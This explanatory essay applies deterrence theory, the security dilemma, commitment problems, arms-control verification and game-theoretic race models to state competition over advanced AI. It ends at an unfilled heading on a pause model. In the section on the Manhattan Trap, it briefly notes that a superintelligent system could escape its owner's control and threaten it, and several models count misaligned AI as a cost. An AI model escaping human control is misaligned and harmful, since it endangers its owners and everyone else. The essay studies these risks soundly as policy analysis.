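# Own capability or negotiated restraint: how states seek security in AI competition

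## Deterrence, arms races and agreements: the ideas behind the question

A state that fears a rival's weapons can build up its own strength, agree with the rival on limits, or do both. Governments have faced this choice over warships, bombers and nuclear missiles, and they now face it over artificial intelligence (AI). Several American companies openly aim to build systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks, and developers in other countries have the same aim. A government that expects its rival to have such systems first must decide how to stay safe in the meantime.

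The strongest form of the fear is that a rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to impose its will on all others and keep that position. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) regard it as an open question whether AI could confer such an advantage. They also point out that believing it could might do damage even if the belief is false, since a government that thinks its survival is at stake may take extreme action against the state ahead of it.

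A state that builds up its arms may deter a rival, or it may frighten the rival into arming faster or attacking. An agreement could spare both sides the expense of arming, but one of them might use it as cover to cheat. Political scientists and economists worked out most of the theory of these risks long before anyone applied it to AI, and the current debate draws heavily on their work.

### Deterrence and credibility

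Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected results of acting unattractive. Deterrence by denial makes the action unlikely to succeed, for example by fortifying a border. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that outweighs the gain, as when a state that cannot stop incoming missiles threatens to destroy the attacker's cities in return. The distinction goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whom the Royal Australian Navy (2025) credits with first defining deterrence by denial, in 1960.

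Both forms fit into one inequality. An attacker holds back when

(chance of retaliation × cost of retaliation) > (chance of success × gain from success).

Suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of gaining 10, so its expected gain is 6. A threatened loss of 20 deters it only if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation above 30 per cent. If better defences cut the chance of success to 10 per cent, the expected gain drops to 1, and the same threat deters the attack if the attacker puts the chance of retaliation above 5 per cent. With denial, a threat can therefore deter an attacker who finds it less credible.

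The difficult part of deterrence by punishment is getting others to believe the threat. A threat or promise is credible when others expect the state to carry it out. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, observed that many territories are not worth a war, so the problem is to keep the threat of war from sounding like a bluff. He wrote that no one doubted American troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt they would defend France. The troops were equally strong in both cases, but the United States seemed to have more at stake in California.

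Deterrence does not require superiority either. *The Art of Commitment* gives the example of Hungary in 1956, where the West did not intervene against the Soviet Union. The West did not believe that the Soviet Union was stronger or that a war would hurt the West more, but the Soviet Union was strong enough, and likely enough to react, to make Hungary not worth the risk. Schelling makes the general point in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that two sides may both be able to hurt each other even though they cannot both overcome each other. A state that falls behind in AI might therefore still deter the leader if it keeps some other means of inflicting pain. The obvious one is a second-strike capability, which means nuclear forces that can survive a first attack and retaliate.

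Credibility matters for promises as much as for threats. "Stop, or we will strike" works only if the opponent also believes that stopping will spare it, since an opponent that expects a strike either way won't be deterred. Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, *National Security Strategy*, list three ways to make such commitments believable: reduce one's own freedom of action, change one's own future payoffs, or manipulate the risk that events get out of hand. All three are harder for a state that expects to become overwhelmingly strong, as the discussion of the commitment problem below explains.

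### The security dilemma and Jervis's four cases

Even a state with no wish to attack anyone may alarm its neighbours by arming. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the classic account of why. A security dilemma arises when one state's measures for its own safety make another less safe and lead it to respond. Householders can bar their windows without threatening their neighbours, but states rarely have anything so harmless available. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast, cut off any trade and isolate any colony. When Germany built a fleet of its own, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, protested that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory would bring Britain nearer to Berlin. Jervis judged the British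 position half correct, because Germany did intend its fleet for use against Britain, but the British overlooked how exposed German trade and colonies already were to the Royal Navy.

A state feels the dilemma more sharply when it has more to lose if it holds back and its rival does not. A state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence before it reacts. Jervis's example is the American argument over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough margin to stay safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while advocates thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic. Much of the disagreement over AI is similarly about whether a country can live with second place.

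Jervis then identified two things that decide whether one state's gain in safety has to come at another's expense. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage. Offence has it when destroying the other side's army and taking its territory is easier than protecting one's own. If a dollar of defence offsets more than a dollar of offence, each side can answer the other's build-up with a smaller one, and the arms race dies down. The balance also matters in a crisis, because states that expect to do better by striking first have reason not to wait. The second is whether states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. If they can, a purely defensive purchase need not worry anybody, and an offensive purchase gives warning.

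Combining the two yields four cases.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive arms look alike** | Arming provokes. Peaceful states buy what aggressors would buy, and striking first pays. Europe before 1914 came close, as its leaders understood it. | Arming deters, at the price of some alarm. A build-up adds more to one side's safety than it takes from the other's. Most periods of history fit here. |
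| **Offensive and defensive arms look different** | Arming for defence need not provoke, but it may not suffice. If the offensive advantage is large enough, even a peaceful state may attack first. | Arming for defence deters and provokes nobody. Europe could have been here in the 1900s, had its leaders understood trenches and machine guns. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because beliefs drive behaviour as much as technology does. Leaders had watched Prussia win wars quickly and with few losses, and assumed the next war would be the same. They were wrong, but they based their plans, alliances and mobilisation schedules on that assumption.

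Nuclear weapons reverse the usual meanings of "offensive" and "defensive". When neither side can protect its cities, a missile good only for hitting cities is defensive, because its owner can credibly use it only to retaliate. Systems that would let a state escape retaliation, such as a missile shield over its own population or a way to find the other side's submarines, are threatening. By that reasoning, an AI system that helped to track submarines would count as offensive even if its owner called it defensive.

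It is unsettled which of the four cases AI belongs to. Offensive and defensive uses seem hard to tell apart, since a model that finds flaws in software can help repair or exploit them, and a data centre looks the same from outside in either case. It is harder to judge whether attackers or defenders gain more, and the answer could change from one generation of models to the next. The framework also warrants some caution. In *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*, the historian Francis Gavin recalls his surprise at finding that Jervis had later argued that the security dilemma did not cause the Cold War. Rivals sometimes arm because they want incompatible things, and reassurance does much less for them than for two frightened states that would both be content with the status quo.

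### The commitment problem

In most accounts of the security dilemma, states arm because they are unsure of each other's intentions. The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), showed that war can break out even between states that know each other's strength and motives perfectly. Because war destroys things of value, there should always be some division of the disputed goods that both sides prefer to fighting, and Fearon asked why states fail to agree on one. Part of his answer is that states hold private information about their strength and resolve and have reason to bluff about it. The other part is the commitment problem, a state's inability to bind itself now not to use power it will gain later. This can make it rational to launch a preventive attack, which aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger rather than to answer an imminent assault.

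In a small example, two states divide a good worth 1 a year, and one of them is in decline because its rival will have powerful AI next year. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.5 chance of winning the whole good permanently, and the war reduces what it gets by 0.1 a year. Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 a year. Once the rival has its AI, the declining state's chance of winning falls to 0.2, and fighting is worth only 0.1 a year. The rival can then dictate terms and has no reason to offer more than 0.1 a year.

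This year the rival still wants to avoid a war, and the most it can offer is the entire good, worth 1. Over four years the declining state compares:

- war now: 4 × 0.4 = 1.6
- the best available peace: 1 + (3 × 0.1) = 1.3

The declining state fights. Both states would do better if the rival could commit to leaving it 0.3 a year in the later years, which would bring the declining state's total under peace to 1.9. The rival would gladly promise this today, but both states know it would have no reason to keep the promise next year.

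Whether the declining state accepts peace depends on the time horizon. Over two years, peace yields 1.1 and war 0.8, so it accepts peace. Over three years, the two yields are equal. A one-off gift can make up for a short period of weakness but not a long one.

Fearon's own model runs for an unlimited number of years. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rising state's chance of winning before and after the shift, c the declining state's cost of war, and δ the weight, between 0 and 1, that both states give to next year relative to this one. The declining state attacks when

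δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

The left side is roughly the size of the coming shift in power. The right side is the cost of war, scaled by a factor that shrinks as the states care more about the future. Fearon stressed that the declining state in this model attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept after the shift, not because it fears a later attack by its rival.

The result depends on the assumption that the stronger state sets the terms and the weaker one accepts them or fights. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, derived a condition that does not need this assumption. In his account, bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next exceeds the surplus that peace would save. In the example, if war also leaves the rival 0.1 a year worse off, the rival can secure 0.7 a year by fighting after the shift, so it would concede at most 0.3. If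 the declining state keeps enough bargaining power to extract all of that, war becomes the better choice only over a horizon longer than seven years, so the danger remains but requires a more lasting loss of power.

The speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. In a related model by Fearon, two states bargain over territory that itself adds to military strength. If each small concession shifts the balance only slightly, they never fight. Powell showed that a single abrupt shift, such as the loss of a mountain pass, can be enough to cause war. He also identified a separate cause of war that is relevant to any policy of relying on one's own strength. A state may prefer to fight if the cost of arming forever to deter a threat exceeds the expected cost of removing it.

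The advantage of striking first creates a separate commitment problem, which links Fearon's argument to Jervis's. Suppose either state would win with probability 0.6 if it struck first, and each would lose the equivalent of 0.05 of the disputed good by fighting. Each would then need at least 0.55 of the good to prefer peace, and the two shares add up to more than the whole. Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages are often this large. The powers of 1914 had lived at peace for years with the same weapons, and he thought first-strike advantages mostly aggravate other causes of war by leaving fewer settlements that both sides would honour. He also thought preventive motives made Germany more willing to risk war in 1914 but did not cause the war alone.

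Several writers have applied this argument to AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* claims that commitment problems, more than private information, create a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence. Patell and Guest give two reasons why a leading state's promises might not reassure its adversaries. A heavy penalty for breaking a promise may seem trivial once the state has gained overwhelming power, and the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. They add that a real adversary would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible and whether the leading state would gain it or abuse it, and that a partly reassured adversary may see no need to attack. The worked example leaves out this uncertainty, so it describes the hardest case.

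Fearon saw one solution that doesn't require trusting a state's future intentions. A rising state can limit the sources of its new strength, or hand some of them over, and it may want to do so because this removes the reason to attack it. The problem then becomes one of arms control.

### Why agreements to limit arms are rare

If arming is expensive and provokes rivals, states ought to agree on limits far more often than they do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman note that the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of everything it produced. The usual explanation for the lack of agreements is fear of secret cheating. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove its compliance by allowing inspections, and they ask why states so often refuse to do so.

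Their answer is that inspectors learn more than whether the state is cheating. Inspectors who confirm that a base has no banned weapons also learn how to attack it. A workable deal must therefore make the inspected state transparent enough for the other side to trust its compliance, but not so transparent that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal.

In their model one state may arm and the other may monitor it. Each period, arming costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the monitoring state detects the attempt with probability τ. A deal deters secret arming when

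δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the surplus from the deal compared with its collapse, G is how much better off the cheater is when newly armed than when caught and punished, and δ again discounts the future. The left side is the reward that a cheater can expect to lose, either because the new arms are discovered once they exist or because monitors catch the attempt earlier. The right side is the cheater's expected gain minus the cost of trying.

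Suppose S is 2, G is 8 and k is 0.2. These numbers are invented, and the example ignores discounting. If arming has a 10 per cent chance of success each period, monitors need to catch about 22 per cent of failed attempts, rising to about 63 per cent if the chance of success is 20 per cent. States therefore need much closer monitoring for capabilities that can be acquired quickly.

The security requirement sets a ceiling on openness (τ), while the deterrence condition sets a floor. As openness increases, so does the monitoring state's payoff from attacking or arming with the help of what it has seen. Above the ceiling, that payoff plus what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and arming exceeds the total value a deal has to share out. If a state's own spies and satellites already provide enough openness to reach the floor, a deal is possible without inspectors. Otherwise,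 a deal is possible only when the floor is no higher than the ceiling.

If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat and however slow the response. With perfect monitoring, a state that faced a cheater would be no worse off than if it had never signed. This assumes that monitoring could in principle be made perfect, which is reasonable for tank factories but more doubtful for software.

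Coe and Vaynman tested the theory in three settings. One was Iraq between 1990 and 2003, where the sites that inspectors most needed to see were also the ones on which Saddam Hussein's survival depended. The Special Security Office both concealed Iraq's weapons programmes and guarded Saddam. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, and he lived in them. The United States was encouraging coups, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to such sites, and senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

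The conferences between the two world wars limited large warships but not armies or aircraft. A battleship took years to build in an open yard, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one without inspections. Aircraft were harder to monitor because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked them, as they had in defeated Germany, but Britain refused because inspection would have shown how far its own stocks had run down. Coe and Vaynman find the same pattern in the Cold War, when the superpowers mainly limited missiles that satellites could count and accepted inspections of others only after redesigning the inspections to protect secrets.

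The cases are impressively varied, and in the naval one the officials' own words fit the theory closely. Coe and Vaynman add that the three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending over two centuries, but this figure measures the size of the arms races, not how much of them the trade-off caused. Iraq is the most debatable case. The political scientists Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro have argued that no inspection could prove that Iraq was not pursuing weapons. Coe and Vaynman reply that the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, did prove it. But a search under military occupation is much easier than one that needs the government's consent. In a 2026 book, Vaynman adds domestic politics to the explanation, arguing that a change of leader or a bout of unrest can make rivals uncertain enough about each other to try an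 agreement they would otherwise have avoided.

### Why compute is a candidate for limits

Most proposals for AI agreements focus on compute rather than capability itself, because a trained model is a file that a person can copy and carry away, and the ideas behind it spread through papers and people. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, defines compute as the chips, data centres and electricity that an AI developer runs. A compute-based commitment is a promise to limit or disclose chips, data centres or training runs.

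Compute has three properties that software lacks. It is physical, and a large data centre occupies a site and draws so much power that it is hard to hide. It is expensive, with the largest sites costing billions of dollars, so few organisations can assemble much of it. It also comes from few suppliers, since a handful of companies design the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures most of them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, building up compute is more like producing nuclear material, which happens slowly in a few big plants, than like assembling a bomb, which a state could do quickly on any of its military bases.

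The comparison with the aircraft factories of the 1930s is less encouraging. Gan points out that the same chips serve customers, train stronger models and support safety research, so counting them does not show what they are being used for. A tight limit would also deprive both countries of commercial services they value, the dilemma Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe in *Dual Use Deception* for technology with both civilian and military uses. And data centres hold trade secrets, military work and other information that a government would not want a rival's inspectors to see.

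A limit on compute could make the shift in power smaller. In the four-year example, the declining state fought because its chance of winning a later war would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. If a limit on the rival's compute kept that chance at 0.4, a later war would be worth 0.3 a year, peace would yield 1 + (3 × 0.3) = 1.9, and the declining state would have no reason to attack. Any limit that kept the chance above 0.3 would have the same effect. But the declining state has to believe that the limit will still hold next year. It needs verification, which is a way for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, and enough time to respond to a breakout, which is a secret or sudden advance by a party that wants to gain a lead.

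## Formal models of states racing to advanced AI

Whether a rival keeps to a limit on compute depends partly on what it could gain by breaking the limit. Since 2013, researchers have built small mathematical models of states or companies racing to build advanced AI. Each model specifies the players, their choices and what each outcome is worth to them. Researchers then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. The models give different results on whether fear of a catastrophe slows a race, mostly because they use different assumptions about what happens to a state that waits.

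### Cutting safety to go faster

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out one of the earliest of these models. In it, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

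Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε, but only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The team stops cutting when the gain and the loss are equal:

se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

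Adding rivals to the race reduces safety because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer for its own carelessness, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
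|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to take risks, and a leader that knows it has a close rival can't be careful without risking its lead. However, if teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, extra teams can make the race slightly safer, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team seldom wins against many others. Public knowledge can also be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little.

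The assumption that the best score always wins leaves no room for luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, relaxed it for a race between two states. If k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, the first state wins with probability

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when m is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when m is 10. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers have to search widely for an idea that works, and high when the new technology refines an existing one. Armstrong and colleagues had in effect assumed that m is infinite.

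In this model, states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut safety drastically. If two states know each other's capability and regard a rival's victory as no better than a disaster, the best level of safety for each is 1 ÷ (m × the rival's chance of winning), up to a maximum of 1. If m is 10 and the states are equally capable, each chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. If one state's capability is higher by 1, the leader chooses about 0.9 and the laggard about 0.1, and the chance of disaster drops to roughly 18 per cent because the careful leader usually wins. If m is only 2, equally capable states choose full safety.

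Averaged over all possible gaps between two states, public knowledge of their capabilities is safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. This result qualifies the earlier warning about information and matters for arms control, because inspectors who check an agreement also reveal how close the rival is. A state that overestimates its rival may take needless risks. Albert Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

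Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. The more the loser influences safety, the more dangerous the race, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution while the other shares the benefit.

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found that a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, withholds a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a wider gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk if their rivalry is mild but raises it if their rivalry is bitter.

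### When danger makes restraint stable

In the models above, states choose how much safety to give up. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND, an American research organisation, reduces the choice to two options. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. One of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both lose c, the expected harm from misaligned AI, misuse or war.

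Let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. If only one country accelerates, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 0.75. The prize for being first is 8 larger than the prize for being second, so accelerating is worth an extra 0.25 × 8 = 2 before subtracting its cost. In both tables, the first number is country 1's payoff and the second is country 2's.

With a cost of 1, below the gain of 2:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
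|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

With a cost of 3, above the gain:

| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 1, 5 |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 5, 1 | 3, 3 |

The first table is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 when they could have had 6 if both had held back. The second table is a coordination game. A country that expects its rival to hold back does better by holding back too, so mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, though mutual acceleration remains one as well.

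The switch happens when the cost c exceeds (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is the extra expected prize a country gains by accelerating. That gain is at most half the gap between first and second place, so the condition is easier to meet than it sounds when Abraham and colleagues summarise it as a comparison between the risk and the first-mover advantage. In the example, the gap is 8 and a cost just above 2 is enough.

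A stable agreement still needs trust. Let q be the probability that one country assigns to its rival's restraint, and c the harm from racing. Holding back is the better choice when q × c exceeds the gain from accelerating. If the gain is 2, q must be above two thirds when c is 3, but only above one fifth when c is 10. The greater the harm, the less assurance a country needs to hold back, and verification can provide some of that assurance.

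Abraham and colleagues also let the choice repeat until AGI arrives, with each country earning ordinary returns from AI in the meantime. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, C the return to each country when both hold back, and F the return to a country that accelerates alone. If each country picks one pace and keeps to it, mutual restraint is stable when

[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

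In the first table, the second bracket equals 2 − 1 = 1. Restraint needs to earn at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone if p is 0.9, and at least 1 more if p is 0.5, so it is harder to sustain when AGI seems near. It is also doubtful that C exceeds F, since a company that pushes ahead usually expects to earn more from customers. Restraint is easier to sustain between countries that can punish each other. If both agree to accelerate forever after any breach, and AGI is far enough off, restraint can hold as long as mutual restraint earns more than mutual racing.

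### A question of trust

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states are already in the second kind of game. Restraint here means not building superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance on nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the two assumptions behind the case for the United States racing to build it, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival.

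If those assumptions hold, a state in the race has to overcome three dangers that advocates of racing tend to leave out. First, a rival that sees the advantage coming has reason to attack the project before it is complete. Second, a system able to defeat the strongest militaries would also be a mortal threat to its owner if it escaped control, and the advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, which leaves little time to develop controls. Third, the few people in charge of such a system could overpower their own country's institutions.

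Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which states prefer mutual restraint to racing and race only if they expect others to do so. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table swaps the 2 and the 0, but the text makes the order clear.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same.

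That low figure depends on racing alone being worth so little compared with mutual restraint, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is. Another of their examples shows how a cautious state could still race. The United States believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also believes there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, which it regards as equally bad. The United States therefore builds, because that is the smaller risk. If verification reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, the United States would hold back.

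*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, uses fewer parameters to derive a threshold for when a state should pause if its rival has paused. Winning with an AI under control is worth W, losing control gives everyone a loss of d, and everyone gets 0 if nobody builds. The state does better to pause when the chance of losing control is greater than W/(W + d). This threshold is 10 per cent if losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50 per cent if it is only as bad as winning is good. A commenter objected that winning might be worth far more to a leader who hoped that superintelligence would prevent death from ageing, which would raise the threshold.

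The post is a reply to the writer Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence offers no guide to AI. A state can build nuclear weapons without using them, but in Ash's view building superintelligence is the same act as using it, and the loser cannot retaliate. The reply is that the harm from losing does not affect the threshold, because it matters only when the rival builds. This is correct, but it understates Ash's worry. Suppose the chance of losing control is 20 per cent and losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing the race is as bad as winning is good, a state should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing the race is as bad as losing control, the figure rises to 80 per cent. A pause is still an equilibrium, but each state must be much more confident that the other will pause.

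*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a RAND model in which the United States and China would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in a single round each does better by sabotaging the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might yield, repeated rounds, and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse, misalignment and the spread of the technology. Repeated play supported restraint in the model by Abraham and colleagues but weakened it in Root's, so it would be unwise to rely on repetition alone.

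### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026) that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision to deploy. In the models described so far, by contrast, a large enough catastrophe gives states a reason to hold back.

Two states are able to deploy AGI, and the one that does so first becomes the leader. Deployment costs I. With probability π the AGI is safe and yields a value V, of which the follower receives a share S. With probability 1 − π it causes a catastrophe that costs each state D, whoever caused it. The payoffs are:

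- leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A state prefers to lead when the first payoff is greater than the second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it vanishes when one is subtracted from the other:

leader − follower = (1 − 2S)πV − I

Setting this to zero gives the value at which a state would rather deploy than let its rival do so:

V = I / [(1 − 2S)π]

D, the size of the disaster, does not appear, so a disaster ten times as large changes nothing. The probability of catastrophe still matters a little, because an unsafe AGI yields no prize.

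If I is 10, π is 0.5 and S is 0, meaning the winner takes everything, a state prefers to deploy first once V exceeds 20. When D is 100, deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V exceeds 120. Tan calls the range between these values the suicide region, because states there deploy at an expected loss. Raising D to 1,000 raises the upper value to 1,020 but leaves the lower one at 20, so greater danger widens the region. The table gives a state's expected payoff when V is 60.

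| | D = 100 | D = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| It deploys first | −30 | −480 |
| Its rival deploys first | −50 | −500 |
| Neither deploys | 0 | 0 |

Deploying first beats following by 20 in both columns. Tan's comparison uses only the top two rows.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. Let π now stand for the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal, and D for the damage from retaliation. If retaliation is credible, a state that waits is safe and gets 0. Nothing cancels, and a state strikes only if

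V > [I + (1 − π)D] / π

With the same numbers, the threshold is 120, and it rises to 1,020 when D is 1,000. More destructive weapons therefore make a first strike less attractive. A secure second-strike capability pushes π towards zero, which raises the threshold without limit. Tan thinks that with AGI, the loser has nothing left to retaliate with, and waiting offers no protection from the leader's mistakes. In a shorter version for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan concludes that building more chips and bigger models does not create stability.

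The first of Tan's two proposed remedies is liability. A state or company would deposit money before deploying and forfeit the money if it deployed without independent safety certification. Because only the leader pays, this cost does not cancel. A planner who cared about both states would count the catastrophe twice and deploy only above a value of 220 in the example. To make a racing state wait that long, the liability has to be 2D, or 200. Tan admits that nobody could post twice the cost of global ruin and sees the remedy as more useful for disasters that people survive. No authority stands above the United States and China to hold their deposits, so between them the scheme would itself need an agreement and a means of enforcing it.

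The second remedy is to share the prize. If the follower receives a quarter of the value, the threshold for deploying doubles from 20 to 40. The threshold reaches the planner's 220 when the follower's share is about 45 per cent, and at 50 per cent neither state gains by going first. But a winner strong enough to dominate its rival could refuse to pay, which is the commitment problem again. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) describes a pact that relies less on later goodwill. The laggard gives up one technology while the leader shares other discoveries, and each side has its own reasons to keep the bargain.

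### Where the models part ways

Tan's model and the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both of the RAND tables above, a country whose rival has accelerated gains 2 by accelerating too, whether the danger subtracts 1 or 3 from its payoff. The danger cancels out, as in Tan's model, because it falls on both countries once either has accelerated. It affects a country's choice only if the rival might hold back. Tan responds that the RAND model describes the time before a race, when states can still choose, while his own describes a race already under way.

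The bottom row of Tan's table therefore matters, because when V is 60, both states prefer 0 to −30, and a state that was sure its rival would wait would wait too. In the nuclear comparison, waiting is also safe only if the rival holds back. Tan gives the waiting state 0 there on the assumption that retaliation has deterred its rival. So the cancellation proves that fear of catastrophe cannot hold back a state that expects its rival to deploy regardless, but it does not prove that restraint is impossible.

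There is a good argument that restraint will unravel. The value of AGI is likely to grow, and once V passes 120, a state does better by deploying even against a patient rival. Each state can foresee this and will want to deploy just before the other does, and then just before that, until neither holds back. Tan's paper does not model this process, because its thresholds come from comparing payoffs at a single moment. It does suggest that shared fear alone won't sustain a pause for long, and that much depends on what each side can do during it, which is the subject of Gan's pause model.

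Restraint also depends on how badly the loser fares. Sharing the prize works in the RAND model for the same reason as in Tan's. If the payoff for coming second in the first table rose from 2 to 7, the gain from accelerating would fall from 2 to 0.75, below the cost of 1, and restraint would become stable. Even without a treaty, a state has less to fear from coming second if it keeps a secure nuclear arsenal or can adopt a rival's technology soon after its invention. A state's own strength can therefore calm a race, as long as it protects the state after a loss and does not help it to win.

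The models also differ from reality, and potentially from each other, on whether one state's caution reduces the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that a single accelerating country causes the full harm, though they acknowledge that two might cause more. Suppose the harm is 3 if one country accelerates and 6 if both do. A country facing an accelerating rival would then get 1 by holding back and 0 by joining in, so it would hold back whatever the rival did, even without an agreement.

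Tan's cancellation similarly requires that both states' systems be equally safe. If a state thinks its own AGI has a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 40 per cent, D no longer cancels out and favours haste. With D at 100, the threshold for deploying falls from 20 to 0. Tan calls this the saviour's trap and sees its logic in public statements by several AI company leaders. A minor disaster that made everyone more afraid would then speed up the race. Conversely, a state that gave its own system a 40 per cent chance and its rival's 50 per cent would wait until V reached 50. Few governments are likely to think this about a rival, though shared safety research or outside testing might narrow the perceived gap.

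A model can show that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but not how bad or how likely American or Chinese leaders think a catastrophe would be. Their behaviour is not enough to establish these beliefs either. Tan regards the faster race of 2024 and 2025, amid experts' warnings, as consistent with the cancellation. But mutual racing is also an equilibrium in both RAND tables and in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, and leaders who disbelieved the warnings would have raced too.

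A race can also occur when the two governments hold different beliefs. Abraham and colleagues assume that both believe the same thing, and list this among the model's limitations. Suppose instead that one country puts the cost of acceleration at 1 and the other puts it at 3. The first accelerates whatever its rival does. The second would prefer mutual restraint, but it knows the first will accelerate, so it does too. Making the second government more worried would not end the race, which continues until the first changes its mind.

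## A worked model of a verified pause while compute grows

A pause on AI development has to last for years, and each side has to be able to respond throughout if the other cheats. Gan modelled how much time each side would have to respond and how that time would change as stocks of compute grew. Gan proposes using the result to test any pause agreement, particularly a proposal called Plan A.

### What Plan A proposes

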